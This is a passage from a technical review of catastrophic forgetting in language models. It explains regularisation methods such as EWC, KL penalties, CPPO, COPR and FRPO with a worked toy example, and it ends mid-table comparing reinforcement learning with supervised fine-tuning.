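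A gradient step on new data changes the weights by d = −η × g_new, where η is the learning rate and g_new is the gradient of the loss on the new data. To first order, this changes the loss on old data by −η × (g_old · g_new), where g_old is the gradient of that loss. This change is zero when the two gradients are perpendicular. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021) concludes that one step does little harm when the gradients are nearly perpendicular, and uses this to explain why wider networks forget less.

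The argument is sound for one small step, but it leaves out the curvature term. It is also of little use for a task the model has learned well, because the old task's gradient is then close to zero, and so is its dot product with any other gradient. A cosine near zero then mostly reflects the direction of a tiny, noisy vector.

The angle between the old and new gradients also changes during training, because moving the weights by d changes the old gradient by about Hd. In the warnings model, the old gradient is exactly zero at the start, so there is no conflict to measure. After one step, the weights are (0.5, 1), the old gradient is (−0.5, −0.5) and the new one is (0.5, 0), which gives a cosine of −0.71. Checking the gradients only before the update would miss this conflict.

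If the old and new gradients stayed exactly perpendicular and the steps were tiny, the old loss wouldn't rise. But a few measurements can't show that the gradients stay perpendicular throughout training, and the effect of a small negative cosine can add up over thousands of steps. The near-zero cosines that Bhandari and colleagues found in two rounds of DPO are therefore compatible with the losses they found on HH-RLHF.

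Reducing the overlap between successive weight updates did not clearly reduce forgetting in one experiment. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, wrote twenty invented facts into a language model one after another, with a new LoRA adapter for each. A penalty that pushed each adapter's input directions away from those of earlier adapters cut the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical. Over three runs, the model correctly answered 46.7% of the harder questions about earlier facts with the penalty and 44.4% without it. This kind of overlap was probably not the main cause of the forgetting, since it was tiny even without the penalty.

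The optimiser can also contribute to forgetting. Most training software uses momentum, so each update combines the current gradient with a running average of earlier ones. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, found that old answers can lose probability even when the current gradient would protect them, mainly because the average still contains earlier gradients from the new task. Resetting the momentum while keeping the first update the same size left the old task with a lower loss in longer runs.

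### Three conditions and three families of remedy

The argument so far depends on three conditions, and each family of remedy removes one of them.

| Condition | In the warnings model | Family of remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new answers depend on the same weights | w₁ affects both questions | Parameter isolation |
| The old examples are missing from the loss | Only the stretching question is in the training data | Replay |
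| The update is large enough to matter | w₁ falls all the way from 1 to 0 | Regularisation |

Each remedy has a drawback in the small model. Freezing w₁ protects the answer to the dose question, but the model then can't learn from the users' feedback on stretching, because the stretching question depends on no other weight. Adding a third weight that is active only for stretching would solve this, but the feedback would no longer carry over to similar questions, so a question about sleep would still get its one warning. Replay requires storing the old example or something like it. Penalizing changes to the weights leaves w₁ somewhere between 0 and 1, so neither group of users gets quite the right answer.

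Regularisation also overlaps with replay when the KL penalty is computed on old prompts, because both then bring old behaviour back into the loss. In the experiments of *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), such a penalty kept the old predictions fixed while the model fitted the new data. The paper also shows that limited capacity makes some forgetting unavoidable, even with replay. For example, if a third item in the warnings model had the input (0, 1) and the target 0, no pair of weights could fit all three items.

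Even when all three conditions hold, forgetting isn't certain. Ruiz-Garcia (2021), in *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer*, repeated McCloskey and Cohen's experiment with a 16-parameter network that adds binary numbers column by column and carries the ones. He trained it for 2,000 steps on the ones facts, then for 2,000 steps on the twos without any old examples. The loss on the ones kept falling because the same weight values worked for both sets of facts. Most user requests don't reduce to one rule, and Ruiz-Garcia had built the column-by-column procedure into the network. Still, the result shows that forgetting depends on whether new and old data pull the shared weights towards different values.

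### What unprotected updates do to language models

McCloskey and Cohen's network was tiny and started from random weights. A large language model has already learned a great deal before it is updated, and in tests of updates without protection against forgetting, the damage varies widely.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, tested SEAL on a 7-billion-parameter model. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", usually a list of facts that follow from the passage, and the software trains a LoRA adapter on it. The model had learned through reinforcement learning to write edits that help it answer questions about the passage without the passage in the prompt. The reward did not measure whether the model retained what it already knew.

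In the forgetting test, the model received a stream of passages and made a new self-edit for each one. After every update, it again answered the questions about all the earlier passages. Scores on those passages declined gradually as the edits accumulated, but they didn't collapse. The reported sequence covers only eight edits, and most scores have a standard error of two to four percentage points, so the overall decline is more informative than the change at any single step.

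Zweiger and colleagues also trained the model on 200 passages in a single run, after which it answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 47.0% when it learned one passage at a time and 32.7% without any training. They suggest that the drop comes from gradient interference, but the two runs used different settings, which may also explain it. The version of the method without reinforcement learning did slightly better with 200 passages (41.0%) than with one (39.7%).

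The losses were much larger when O'Neill and colleagues wrote twenty facts, one after another, into Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. One invented fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled. When each fact came as the same statement in two fixed formats, the model answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly after the last fact. It answered 46% correctly when each fact came as 24 varied examples, such as paraphrases, question-answer pairs and consequences of the fact.

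To find out whether the old or the new training data made the difference, they trained the model on one fact, then on ten more, and varied the form of the data separately at each stage. When they used repeated statements for the ten later facts, retention of the first fact was 9.0% or 7.8%, depending on how the model had learned it. When they used varied examples for the later facts, retention was 47.8% or 44.2%. How the model had learned the first fact made no clear difference, as one would expect if the damage comes from the new update. A raw correction from a user is more like a repeated statement than a set of 24 varied examples, so developers who train directly on corrections may be choosing the more harmful option.

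Learning new things in sequence still erases earlier learning, as it did in 1989. *Knowledge editing* methods change specific facts by altering selected weights. According to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), 10,000 such edits remain effective when made as one batch, but edits made one after another erase earlier ones and can ruin the model's general abilities. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a language model learned four sets of 500 facts in turn, under a constraint that kept the stored model file unchanged. After learning the other three sets, the model retained 31% of its recall of the first.

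### Lost answers and lost knowledge

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone from the weights, as Hetherington and Seidenberg suspected in 1989. They repeated the arithmetic experiment until the network got only 12.5% of the ones facts right, then trained it on a mixture of the ones and a new set, the threes. After five passes it got 97.5% of the ones right. It did about as well on the threes, so this recovery alone proves little. But over 25 passes it made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes, which suggests that some of the old learning had survived.

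O'Neill and colleagues found something similar in the probabilities. In 54 cases, the model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact but still gave a plain statement of the fact a higher probability than the original model did. In the median case, 69% of the increase from the original training remained. Ruscio and colleagues found that old answers as a group lost probability to text outside the set of possible answers, while the models usually became better at telling the old answers apart.

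Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, studied where in the network forgetting occurs. They distinguished the backbone, the layers that turn text into internal features, from the head, the last layer, which turns features into an answer. The models learned 5 to 15 classification tasks in a row, such as sorting news by topic or recognising what a bank customer wants. The tasks shared no labels, and at the end each model had to choose among the labels from every task.

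Researchers scored each model in three ways. The first score used the model's own output head, which produces the answers a user sees. For the second, they froze the backbone and trained a new classifier, called a probe, on its features. For the third, they trained no classifier and checked whether the features of examples with the same label still lay close together. After plain sequential training, the first score suggested severe forgetting, the probe recovered almost everything, and the third score fell in between.

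Kim and colleagues then froze three generative models after sequential training and retrained only the last layer. After plain sequential training, the average score was 11.07, compared with 96.38 for models trained on all the tasks together. Retraining the last layer raised it to 74.73, closing 74.6% of the gap. For three methods that use replay or distillation, retraining the last layer raised scores from about 41 to between 94 and 96, closing 96% to 99% of the gap. Most of the apparent loss of knowledge was therefore a mismatch between the features and the last layer.

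The rest was a real loss in the backbone. With plain sequential training, this loss was close to zero on TACRED, a set of sentences for identifying relations between people and organisations, but about 44 points on FewRel, another set for the same kind of task. A developer could not have told the two cases apart from the first score alone.

These recovery figures are upper estimates for practical use, because the researchers retrained the head on data from each task before testing on that task. In a more realistic version with about one stored example per label, Llama-3.2-1B's average score rose by 23.8 points. The tests probably also exaggerate the head's role compared with its role in a chatbot. When every task brings new labels, training keeps lowering the probability of the old ones, whereas user feedback mostly concerns words that the model keeps using.

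The three scores also lead to different conclusions about stability and plasticity. When scored on their features, models that kept more of the old tasks gained less from the new ones. The correlation averaged −0.74 and was negative in all 150 combinations of model, clustering method and metric. With the model's own head or the probe, the correlation was weak and its sign varied between models. Some negative correlation is expected from the arithmetic, because a higher score right after learning a task raises the measured gain and lowers the measured retention. But this applies to all three scores, so it can't by itself explain why the pattern is consistent only in the features.

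On a set of banking questions, LoRA lost 1.91 points on the feature measure and full fine-tuning lost 3.71, but LoRA gained only 2.70 points on new tasks, while full fine-tuning gained 6.06. When scored through the models' own heads, both methods lost more than 82 points, so the scores developers usually report did not show this trade-off.

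## Regularisation: penalising change in weights or in behaviour

Developers can apply a regularisation penalty either to the model's weights or to its answers.

### Elastic weight consolidation

The simplest weight penalty is the sum of the squared changes to all the weights, with each weight counted equally. But the model's old answers depend on some weights far more than others, so elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to those weights more heavily. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived EWC from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis in light of new evidence.

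Here the hypothesis is a setting of the weights w. Call the old data A and the new data B. If the two are independent, Bayes' rule gives

log p(w | A, B) = log p(B | w) + log p(w | A) − log p(B)

Training maximises the right-hand side over the weights w. The first term is the negative of the loss on the new data, and the last term doesn't depend on w. The middle term, the probability of the weights given the old data, contains all the information from the old data.

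Nobody can compute that probability exactly for a neural network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a bell curve centred on the old weights w\*. The curve should be narrow for a weight that old answers depend on and wide for a weight that hardly affects them. The Fisher information supplies the width:

Fᵢ = average of ( ∂ log p(y | x) / ∂wᵢ )²

The average runs over old inputs x and their answers y. If a small change to a weight hardly affects the probability of the answers, Fᵢ is close to zero. Near a minimum of the old loss, the Fisher information equals the curvature that determines how much an update hurts, but it needs only first derivatives. The logarithm of a bell curve is quadratic, so the loss becomes

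loss = loss on new data + (λ/2) × sum over all weights of Fᵢ × (wᵢ − w\*ᵢ)²

where λ sets how much the old data count. Each term acts like a spring that ties a weight to its old value, with a stiffer spring for a more important weight.

Adding a third weight to the warnings model from the last section illustrates this. The weight, w₃, starts at 0 and is active only for stretching questions. The old dose question doesn't use w₃, so F₃ is 0, while F₁ and F₂ are both 1. When users ask for no warnings on stretching, EWC leaves w₁ at 1 and moves w₃ to −1, which removes the stretching warning and keeps both dose warnings. A uniform penalty with λ = 1 spreads the change over w₁ and w₃, so the model gives 0.33 warnings on stretching and 1.67 on doses.

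Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the pixels of every image in a different fixed way, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. With ordinary training, the network quickly lost the first task while learning the second. Penalising changes to all weights equally preserved much of the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned both, and its error rate grew only modestly over a longer series of tasks.

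"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" tests elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on an agent that plays ten Atari games, presented in random order, with up to one point per game for human-level play. Without EWC, the total stayed below one because the agent never learned to play more than one game. With EWC, it learned many, though it scored less than ten separate networks would have. The agent needed a program to recognise which game it was playing, because EWC computes the Fisher information each time the task changes. With a stream of user feedback, a developer would have to choose when to compute it and on which old prompts.

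### What the diagonal shortcut misses

The full Fisher information is a matrix with an entry Fᵢⱼ for every pair of weights. The penalty based on it is (λ/2) × the sum over all pairs of dᵢ × Fᵢⱼ × dⱼ, where dᵢ is the change in weight i. That matrix is too large to store for a language model, so EWC keeps only its diagonal, which has one number per weight.

The original two-weight model shows the cost. It gives w₁ warnings on stretching and w₁ + w₂ on doses, and it starts at (1, 1). Every entry of its Fisher matrix is 1. With the diagonal and λ = 1, training minimises

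½w₁² + ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)²

The minimum is at (0.5, 1), so both answers are off by 0.5. With the full matrix, the last two terms become ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², and training reaches (0, 2), where both answers are correct.

| Penalty | w₁ | w₂ | Warnings on stretching (target 0) | Warnings on doses (target 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Diagonal, λ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Diagonal, λ = 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
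| Full matrix, any λ above 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

No value of λ fixes the diagonal version, because the two errors always add up to one warning. The off-diagonal entries capture how a rise in w₂ can make up for a fall in w₁. Without them, the penalty is 1 for moving to (0, 2), which is harmless, but only 0.5 for moving to (0, 1), which spoils the dose answer. The diagonal version can therefore penalise a harmless update more than a harmful one. It works well when old and new answers depend on different weights, as in the three-weight example, and poorly when several weights produce an answer together.

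EWC's penalty can also be too lax. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on one game and added random noise to its weights. Noise that mostly changed the weights with low Fisher values did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the Fisher values do help identify which weights matter. But noise restricted to directions that the Fisher estimate rated as irrelevant, which should have done no harm, did as much as the noise concentrated in low-Fisher weights. They concluded that EWC underestimates the importance of some weights.

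Some methods keep more of the matrix's structure than its diagonal. For image-generating diffusion models, *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) replaces the diagonal with a rank-1 matrix, the product of one vector with itself. This would be exact in the warnings model, because the full matrix there is the vector (1, 1) times itself. A chatbot has many abilities, so it would probably need many such vectors.

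### Penalties on behaviour

A developer can also leave the weights free and penalise changes in the answers. Learning without Forgetting, which Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem proposed in 2016 for image classifiers, keeps a frozen copy π₀ of the old model and compares the two models' outputs. Written with KL divergence, the loss is

loss = loss on new data + λ × average over inputs x of KL( π₀(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) )

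where the dot stands for all possible answers. The comparison uses the new inputs, so the method needs no old data.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) contains a similar term, the KL penalty that developers subtract from the reward. RLHF maximises

average reward r(x, y) − β × average over prompts x of KL( π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x) )

The RLHF term uses the divergence in the opposite direction from Learning without Forgetting. Suppose the old model gives two good answers to a prompt with probability 0.5 each, and the update moves them to 0.98 and 0.02. The RLHF term is then 0.60, and it would rise only to 0.69 if the second answer disappeared completely. The Learning without Forgetting term is already 1.27 and grows without limit as the second answer's probability approaches zero. The RLHF term mainly discourages answers that the old model would not have given, so it does less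 to stop the model from dropping some of its old ones.

*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tried a behaviour penalty against a severe case of forgetting. A single language model acts as an agent, predicts how its action will turn out, writes a critique and then proposes a better action, which becomes the training target. Prompts alone define some of these roles. Training made the model worse at following those prompts, and in every run the score eventually collapsed to 0.

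Hong and colleagues then added two KL penalties that kept the model close to its initial version in two of these roles. The penalties prevented the collapse and allowed longer training, but the extra training did not significantly improve the final score, so they left the penalties out and stopped training before the collapse. Early stopping is an option when the training budget is fixed, but it helps less with a feedback stream, where the updates have no planned end.

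### Which prompts the penalty covers

A behaviour penalty protects only the answers it is computed on. In the warnings model, the old version gives one warning on stretching. A penalty of ½(w₁ − 1)² on that answer, in the style of Learning without Forgetting, leads to (0.5, 1), the same poor compromise as the diagonal Fisher. It opposes the change users asked for and does not specifically protect the dose answer. Applied to the dose answer instead, the penalty is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², and training reaches (0, 2).

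In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in models that process images and text. They trained the models by reinforcement learning on recent tasks in medicine, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts. Their baseline was GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. GRPO's usual KL penalty, measured on prompts from the current task, did not reduce forgetting, and it slowed learning on the new tasks.

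They also proved a limit on the damage when the penalty covers the old prompts:

drop in average reward on the old task ≤ B × √( H/2 × D )

B is the largest possible difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, and H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens. D is the KL divergence per token between the old and new policies, averaged over old prompts and the old model's answers to them. With rewards from 0 to 1 and answers of up to 100 tokens, a D of 0.0002 limits the drop in reward to 0.1. A D of 0.02 gives a limit of 1, which is the largest drop possible and so guarantees nothing. The bound shows that D is the right quantity to control, but it is too loose to give a useful guarantee for an ordinary update.

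Luo and colleagues also connect the two kinds of penalty. The divergence from the old policy and its slope are both zero at the old weights, so for small weight changes dᵢ the divergence depends mainly on its curvature, which is the Fisher information F. The KL penalty on old prompts is therefore approximately ½ Σᵢⱼ dᵢFᵢⱼdⱼ, which is the EWC penalty before EWC drops the off-diagonal terms. A weight penalty is in effect a rough substitute for a behaviour penalty on prompts that the developer no longer has.

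Continual Policy Optimization avoids computing the Fisher information. After each task it marks the weights that moved most during training, on the assumption that these matter most for that task, and penalises later updates for moving them. The marked set grows with each task. The method reduced forgetting in models of three sizes and still allowed them to learn. The link between movement and importance only has to be strong for a substantial share of the important weights. But the marked set is empty at the start, so during the first update no penalty protects what the model learned in pretraining.

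### Weighting each answer: CPPO

Continual preference learning trains a model on one set of human preferences after another. An obvious approach is to maximise the reward on the new prompts while penalising KL divergence from the previous policy on the old ones. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) argue in *CPPO* that this preserves too much, because the old policy also gave bad answers. They prefer to keep only the behaviour that earns a high reward.

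The method builds on PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO. It records the probability and reward of each answer the model samples, and counts either value as high or low if it is more than a chosen number of standard deviations above or below the average. Two weights then control how strongly the answer affects learning and how strongly the penalty holds the model to its old probability for that answer.

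| Answer | Probability | Reward | Weight on learning | Weight on retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance | High | High | Raised | Raised |
| Overfitting | High | Low | Raised | Lowered |
| High-variance | Low | High | Raised | Lowered |
| Noisy | Low | Low | Lowered | Lowered |
| Normal | Any other combination | | Unchanged | Unchanged |

If the model often gives an answer that now earns a low reward, the update should make that answer less likely, and a strong retention penalty would hinder this. CPPO sets the weights either by adjusting them in proportion to the distance from the average or by running a short optimisation for each batch.

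The penalty is the squared difference between the new and old log-probability of the answer's actual tokens. For 512 summaries of 50 tokens each and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a full KL divergence would require storing 1.28 billion probabilities, while CPPO stores only 25,600.

Zhang and colleagues tested CPPO on summaries of Reddit posts, first from a forum about relationships and then from 28 other categories such as books and cooking. They assumed the developer had lost access to the old data. CPPO did better than both PPO with retraining and other continual learning methods. But both tasks were Reddit summarisation, so a penalty on new prompts can plausibly protect old ones, and two tasks is a very short sequence.

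The same experiment shows that reward models forget too. After training on the second set of preferences, the reward model's accuracy on the first fell from 74.4% to 69.7%. With a weight penalty similar to EWC, it fell only to 72.0%. Accuracy on the second set was almost the same, at 74.8% with the penalty and 75.0% without it. This forgetting affects any method that uses a current reward model to decide which old answers to protect.

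### A fixed target for each task: COPR

COPR (continual optimal policy regularisation) gives the model a fixed target for each task and later penalises it for drifting from the old targets. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024) described an early version in *COPR*. A fuller paper, *COPR* (2024), adds penalty weights that adjust during training.

The target comes from the RLHF objective, whose best possible solution has a known form:

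π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the model before the current task. The best policy multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, and Z(x) makes the results add up to 1. Computing Z(x) would require summing over every possible answer, which is infeasible, so COPR considers only the few answers that people have ranked for each prompt. It rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 over those answers alone, and Z(x) cancels out. The result is COPR's sampling distribution.

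The reward comes from the ranking. With J answers, the one in place j, counting from the worst, gets (2j − J − 1)/J, so two answers get −0.5 and +0.5. Suppose the old model found both equally likely and β is 1. The target probability for the better answer is then e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5), or 0.73. If the old model gave the better answer a probability of only 0.2, the target is 0.40. Training fits the model to these target probabilities by minimising a KL divergence, and a second term makes the best answer more likely overall. The targets give training a definite stopping point, which DPO lacks because its loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens. COPR argues that DPO therefore overfits when it trains repeatedly on the same stored pairs.

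To protect old preferences, COPR keeps 5% of the prompts from each earlier task, together with their targets. This makes it partly a replay method. For each old task i it sets a constraint:

KL( current shares ‖ old target ), averaged over the stored prompts of task i ≤ dᵢ

The limit dᵢ is the value of this divergence when the new task begins, so the model must not end up further from the old target than it started. Each constraint has a multiplier λᵢ, which is its weight in the loss. After each training step, the software updates the multiplier:

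ln λᵢ ← ln λᵢ + α × λᵢ × ( current divergence − dᵢ )

With λᵢ = 1, α = 1, a limit of 0.10 and a current divergence of 0.15, the multiplier rises to about 1.05. If the divergence falls below the limit, the multiplier shrinks and restricts learning less.

In tests of COPR, Llama-7B was trained on three tasks in a row. It learned to answer questions using preferences from HH-RLHF, then to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), and then to continue IMDB film reviews in a positive tone. Separate models scored the outputs from 0 to 1.

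| Method | Average final score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on each task in turn | 0.720 | 0.043 |
| The same with a uniform weight penalty | 0.728 | 0.024 |
| The same with EWC | 0.736 | 0.013 |
| The same with Learning without Forgetting | 0.732 | 0.017 |
| DPO with 5% replay | 0.758 | 0.024 |
| COPR | 0.774 | 0.029 |
| COPR without the constraints | 0.700 | 0.054 |
| COPR with fixed multipliers | 0.761 | 0.031 |

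(The three task scores in the first row average 0.708, slightly less than the printed 0.720.) Retraining with RLHF on all the data each time a task arrives, which the researchers treat as an upper limit, gives an average of 0.786.

COPR had the best average of the sequential methods, even though it forgot more than twice as much as EWC, because it learned more in the first place. Its final score on HH-RLHF was 0.860, against 0.792 for EWC. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because EWC was added to supervised fine-tuning, which learns only from the preferred answers, while COPR also learns from the rejected ones. Removing COPR's constraints is a better test of the penalty. It lowered the average by 0.074 and nearly doubled forgetting.

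COPR's average was 0.764 with 1% of the old data in memory and 0.784 with 10%. It ranged from 0.762 to 0.784 when the order of the tasks changed. Human judges and GPT-4 also preferred COPR's answers to those of DPO with replay. But the test has three clearly separate tasks, none of which involves people reversing an earlier preference, and COPR must know which task each stored prompt came from.

### Averaging old and new weights

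A developer can also train without any penalty and then move the result part of the way back:

averaged weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × new weights

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared this with several other remedies for the alignment tax, the loss of general abilities that comes with training on human preferences. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA, a model with 3 billion weights, on conversations, then repeatedly had it write several answers to each prompt and trained it on the one that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

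The remedies included early stopping, uniform weight penalties, LoRA and a penalty on changes in the output. All of them reduced the loss of general abilities but also lowered the reward somewhat. Averaging the old and new weights gave the best trade-off at nearly every setting. It also lets a developer try many ratios after a single training run and compare them on a retention test. Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which by their formula gives the old weights 80% of the average, and report that this reduces forgetting without hurting the reward. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that every remedy lowered the reward.

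Averaging can't solve the warnings problem. The old weights are (1, 1) and unprotected training ends at (0, 1), so every average lies on the line between them and misses (0, 2). Lin and colleagues attribute averaging's success in large models to features, the patterns in the input that a network uses. Two models may use different features for similar tasks, and an average that uses both sets fails less often. Lin and colleagues' proof covers a simplified classifier, and they expect the effect to be strongest in the early layers, where different tasks need similar features.

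In one experiment, averaging only the first 8 of the 26 layers improved both the reward and the general abilities. A further version let the averaging ratio differ between the early, middle and late layers and used the combination with the highest reward. Applied to Zephyr-7B-β, a model already trained with DPO, this raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.10% to 9.32% and the reading score from 37.47 to 38.93, with smaller gains in common sense and translation. The gains are modest, but they show that a model doesn't always have to give up new learning to keep old abilities.

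### Preparing the model before the update

All the remedies so far act during or after the update that causes the damage. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, instead change the training before it. Their method, called FRPO, looks for a policy that would still earn a high reward after later fine-tuning has moved it in the worst possible direction. It maximises

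the lowest average reward of any policy Q with KL( Q ‖ π ) ≤ ρ, minus β × KL( π ‖ π₀ )

where ρ limits how far the later update can go. Checking every such Q is impossible, but the worst case has an exact solution, which replaces the average reward for each prompt with

−λ × log( average of exp( −r/λ ) )

Low rewards dominate this expression when λ is small. Suppose one policy always earns 0.8, while another earns 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 0.9, but with λ = 0.2 it scores only 0.45 and the first scores 0.80, because a later update could easily make the second policy's occasional failures common. As λ grows, the expression approaches the plain average and the method becomes GRPO. Both methods use the same amount of compute.

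Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and then fine-tuned it on 25,000 programming examples with LoRA.

| Mathematics training | Maths score before → after programming | Programming score before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0 → 42.3 | 57.1 → 62.5 |
| FRPO, λ = 2 | 73.0 → 64.5 | 57.9 → 62.4 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.1 | 71.6 → 54.6 | 57.7 → 61.7 |

With λ = 2, the model kept 22 more points of its mathematics performance and learned programming equally well. A smaller λ made training too conservative and protected earlier skills less. In a separate test, models trained to refuse harmful requests kept more of that behaviour after fine-tuning on general instructions or school mathematics. They learned the mathematics about as well as with GRPO.

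Fine-tuning in their experiments usually moved the policy by a KL divergence of 0.02 to 0.3 per token, and beyond 0.3 the models' general helpfulness collapsed. A developer who updates a model every week would have to keep the total drift within that range or repeat the robust training. The method also protects only the behaviour that the robust training rewarded, not everything a chatbot learned in pretraining.

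### Does a penalty also block wanted change?

Regularisation preserves what a model has already learned, but the purpose of learning from feedback is to change the model. Uniform penalties blocked new learning in the digit experiments, and GRPO's KL penalty did so in Luo and colleagues' experiments. The conflict is strongest when the old and new data have different target answers for the same prompt. If users want the doctor's recommendation removed and the penalty covers the prompts where it appears, any setting of λ is a compromise between removing it and keeping it.

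In other cases the conflict may come from a crude penalty. The warnings model can satisfy both groups, and fails only when the penalty measures the wrong thing. In the COPR benchmark, EWC even improved the score on the last task, from 0.580 to 0.645. No training followed that task, so forgetting can't explain the difference, but the penalty may have reduced overfitting.

Several methods try to make the penalty more selective. CPPO judges old answers with the current reward model, so protection weakens when people stop liking an answer. In robotics, *Compatibility-Conditioned Policy Preservation for Continual Vision-Language-Action Learning* (2026) adjusts the penalty according to how well the old behaviour fits what the robot currently perceives. This reduced forgetting and raised the final success rate on two sets of simulated tasks. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual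 Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives extra reward to answers that drift little from the earlier policy, so if two answers solve the new task equally well, training favours the one closer to the old behaviour. The last two methods work with images, and neither has to deal with users who contradict one another.

When a model is updated repeatedly, the developer must choose which earlier version the penalty measures change from. Suppose users of the two-weight model repeat their complaint about stretching in five successive updates, and the developer uses the diagonal penalty with λ = 1. If the penalty always measures change from the previous version, w₁ halves with each update, falling from 1 to 0.03. The dose answer then has 1.03 warnings, almost the same as with no penalty. If the penalty always measures change from the original version, w₁ stays at 0.5 and the users never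 get what they asked for, however often they complain. Weight averaging with α = 0.5 gives the same two results.

A developer can avoid this choice by keeping separate references for separate behaviours, as COPR does with its stored prompts and targets. The old targets then apply until someone removes them. If a user asked for short answers in March and long ones in June, the stored March targets would continue to penalise long answers.

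## Learning from the model's own answers

A penalty is less necessary when training changes the model less, and that depends partly on who wrote the answers. A developer can train a chatbot on answers from a person, a stronger model or an old log, or on answers that the chatbot has just produced. In several experiments since 2025, training on the chatbot's own fresh answers did far less damage to its earlier abilities.

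### Why a model's own answers change it less

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, three of them correct. A developer who wants the model to give only correct answers can achieve that in two ways.

| Answer | Correct? | Old model | Trained on its own correct answers | Trained on answer D alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0 |
| B | Yes | 0.099 | 0.198 | 0 |
| C | No | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
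| D | Yes | 0.001 | 0.002 | 1 |

In the first case, the model samples answers and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for the wrong one. In 1,000 samples it produces A about 400 times, B about 99 times and D once. Training reinforces the three in those proportions, so their relative shares stay the same. In the second case, the developer trains only on D, perhaps because a stronger model wrote it. Both models end up always answering correctly, but the KL divergence of the new policy from the old is log 2, or 0.69, in the first case and log 1,000, or 6.91, in the second.

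No always-correct policy can have a divergence below 0.69 here. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves the general rule that dropping the wrong answers and keeping the correct ones in their original proportions is the smallest change, in KL divergence, that makes a model fully correct. The paper also proves that policy-gradient training ends at the always-correct policy closest to the starting one, but only under conditions that neural networks do not generally meet. The proof explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee what any particular model will do.

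In a single gradient step, supervised training on a token pushes up its logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. The factor is 0.1 for a token with p = 0.9 and 0.99 for a token with p = 0.01. A model's own answers consist mostly of tokens with a high p, so training on them produces small gradients, and small updates usually interfere less with old answers.

Sampling works badly when the model rarely produces the right answer. If D were the only correct answer, 999 of every 1,000 samples would get no reward and the model would learn very slowly. When a user reports that a tax rate has changed, the model would hardly ever write the new rate by itself, so text written by someone else is better training material, even though training on it changes the model more.

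### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can in simulation. They trained some models by supervised fine-tuning, using target answers from the stronger models DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o for mathematics and chemistry. They trained the others by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended only on success and no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming, and the robot-control model on opening and closing drawers.

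A run with a high learning rate usually learns more and also forgets more, so comparing single runs could favour either method. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. Reinforcement learning improved the new task with almost no loss on the old benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only with substantial losses on the old benchmarks, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp drop. Using a larger model did not remove this trade-off on the chemistry questions, where supervised fine-tuning showed it at both 7 and 14 billion weights.

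In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) independently found the same pattern in four Llama and Qwen models. They trained each model on one task, then measured the average drop on the other tasks, on a mathematics benchmark and on two safety tests. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in percentage points. The answers used for supervised training came from a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

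| New task | Supervised: gain on the task | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain on the task | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
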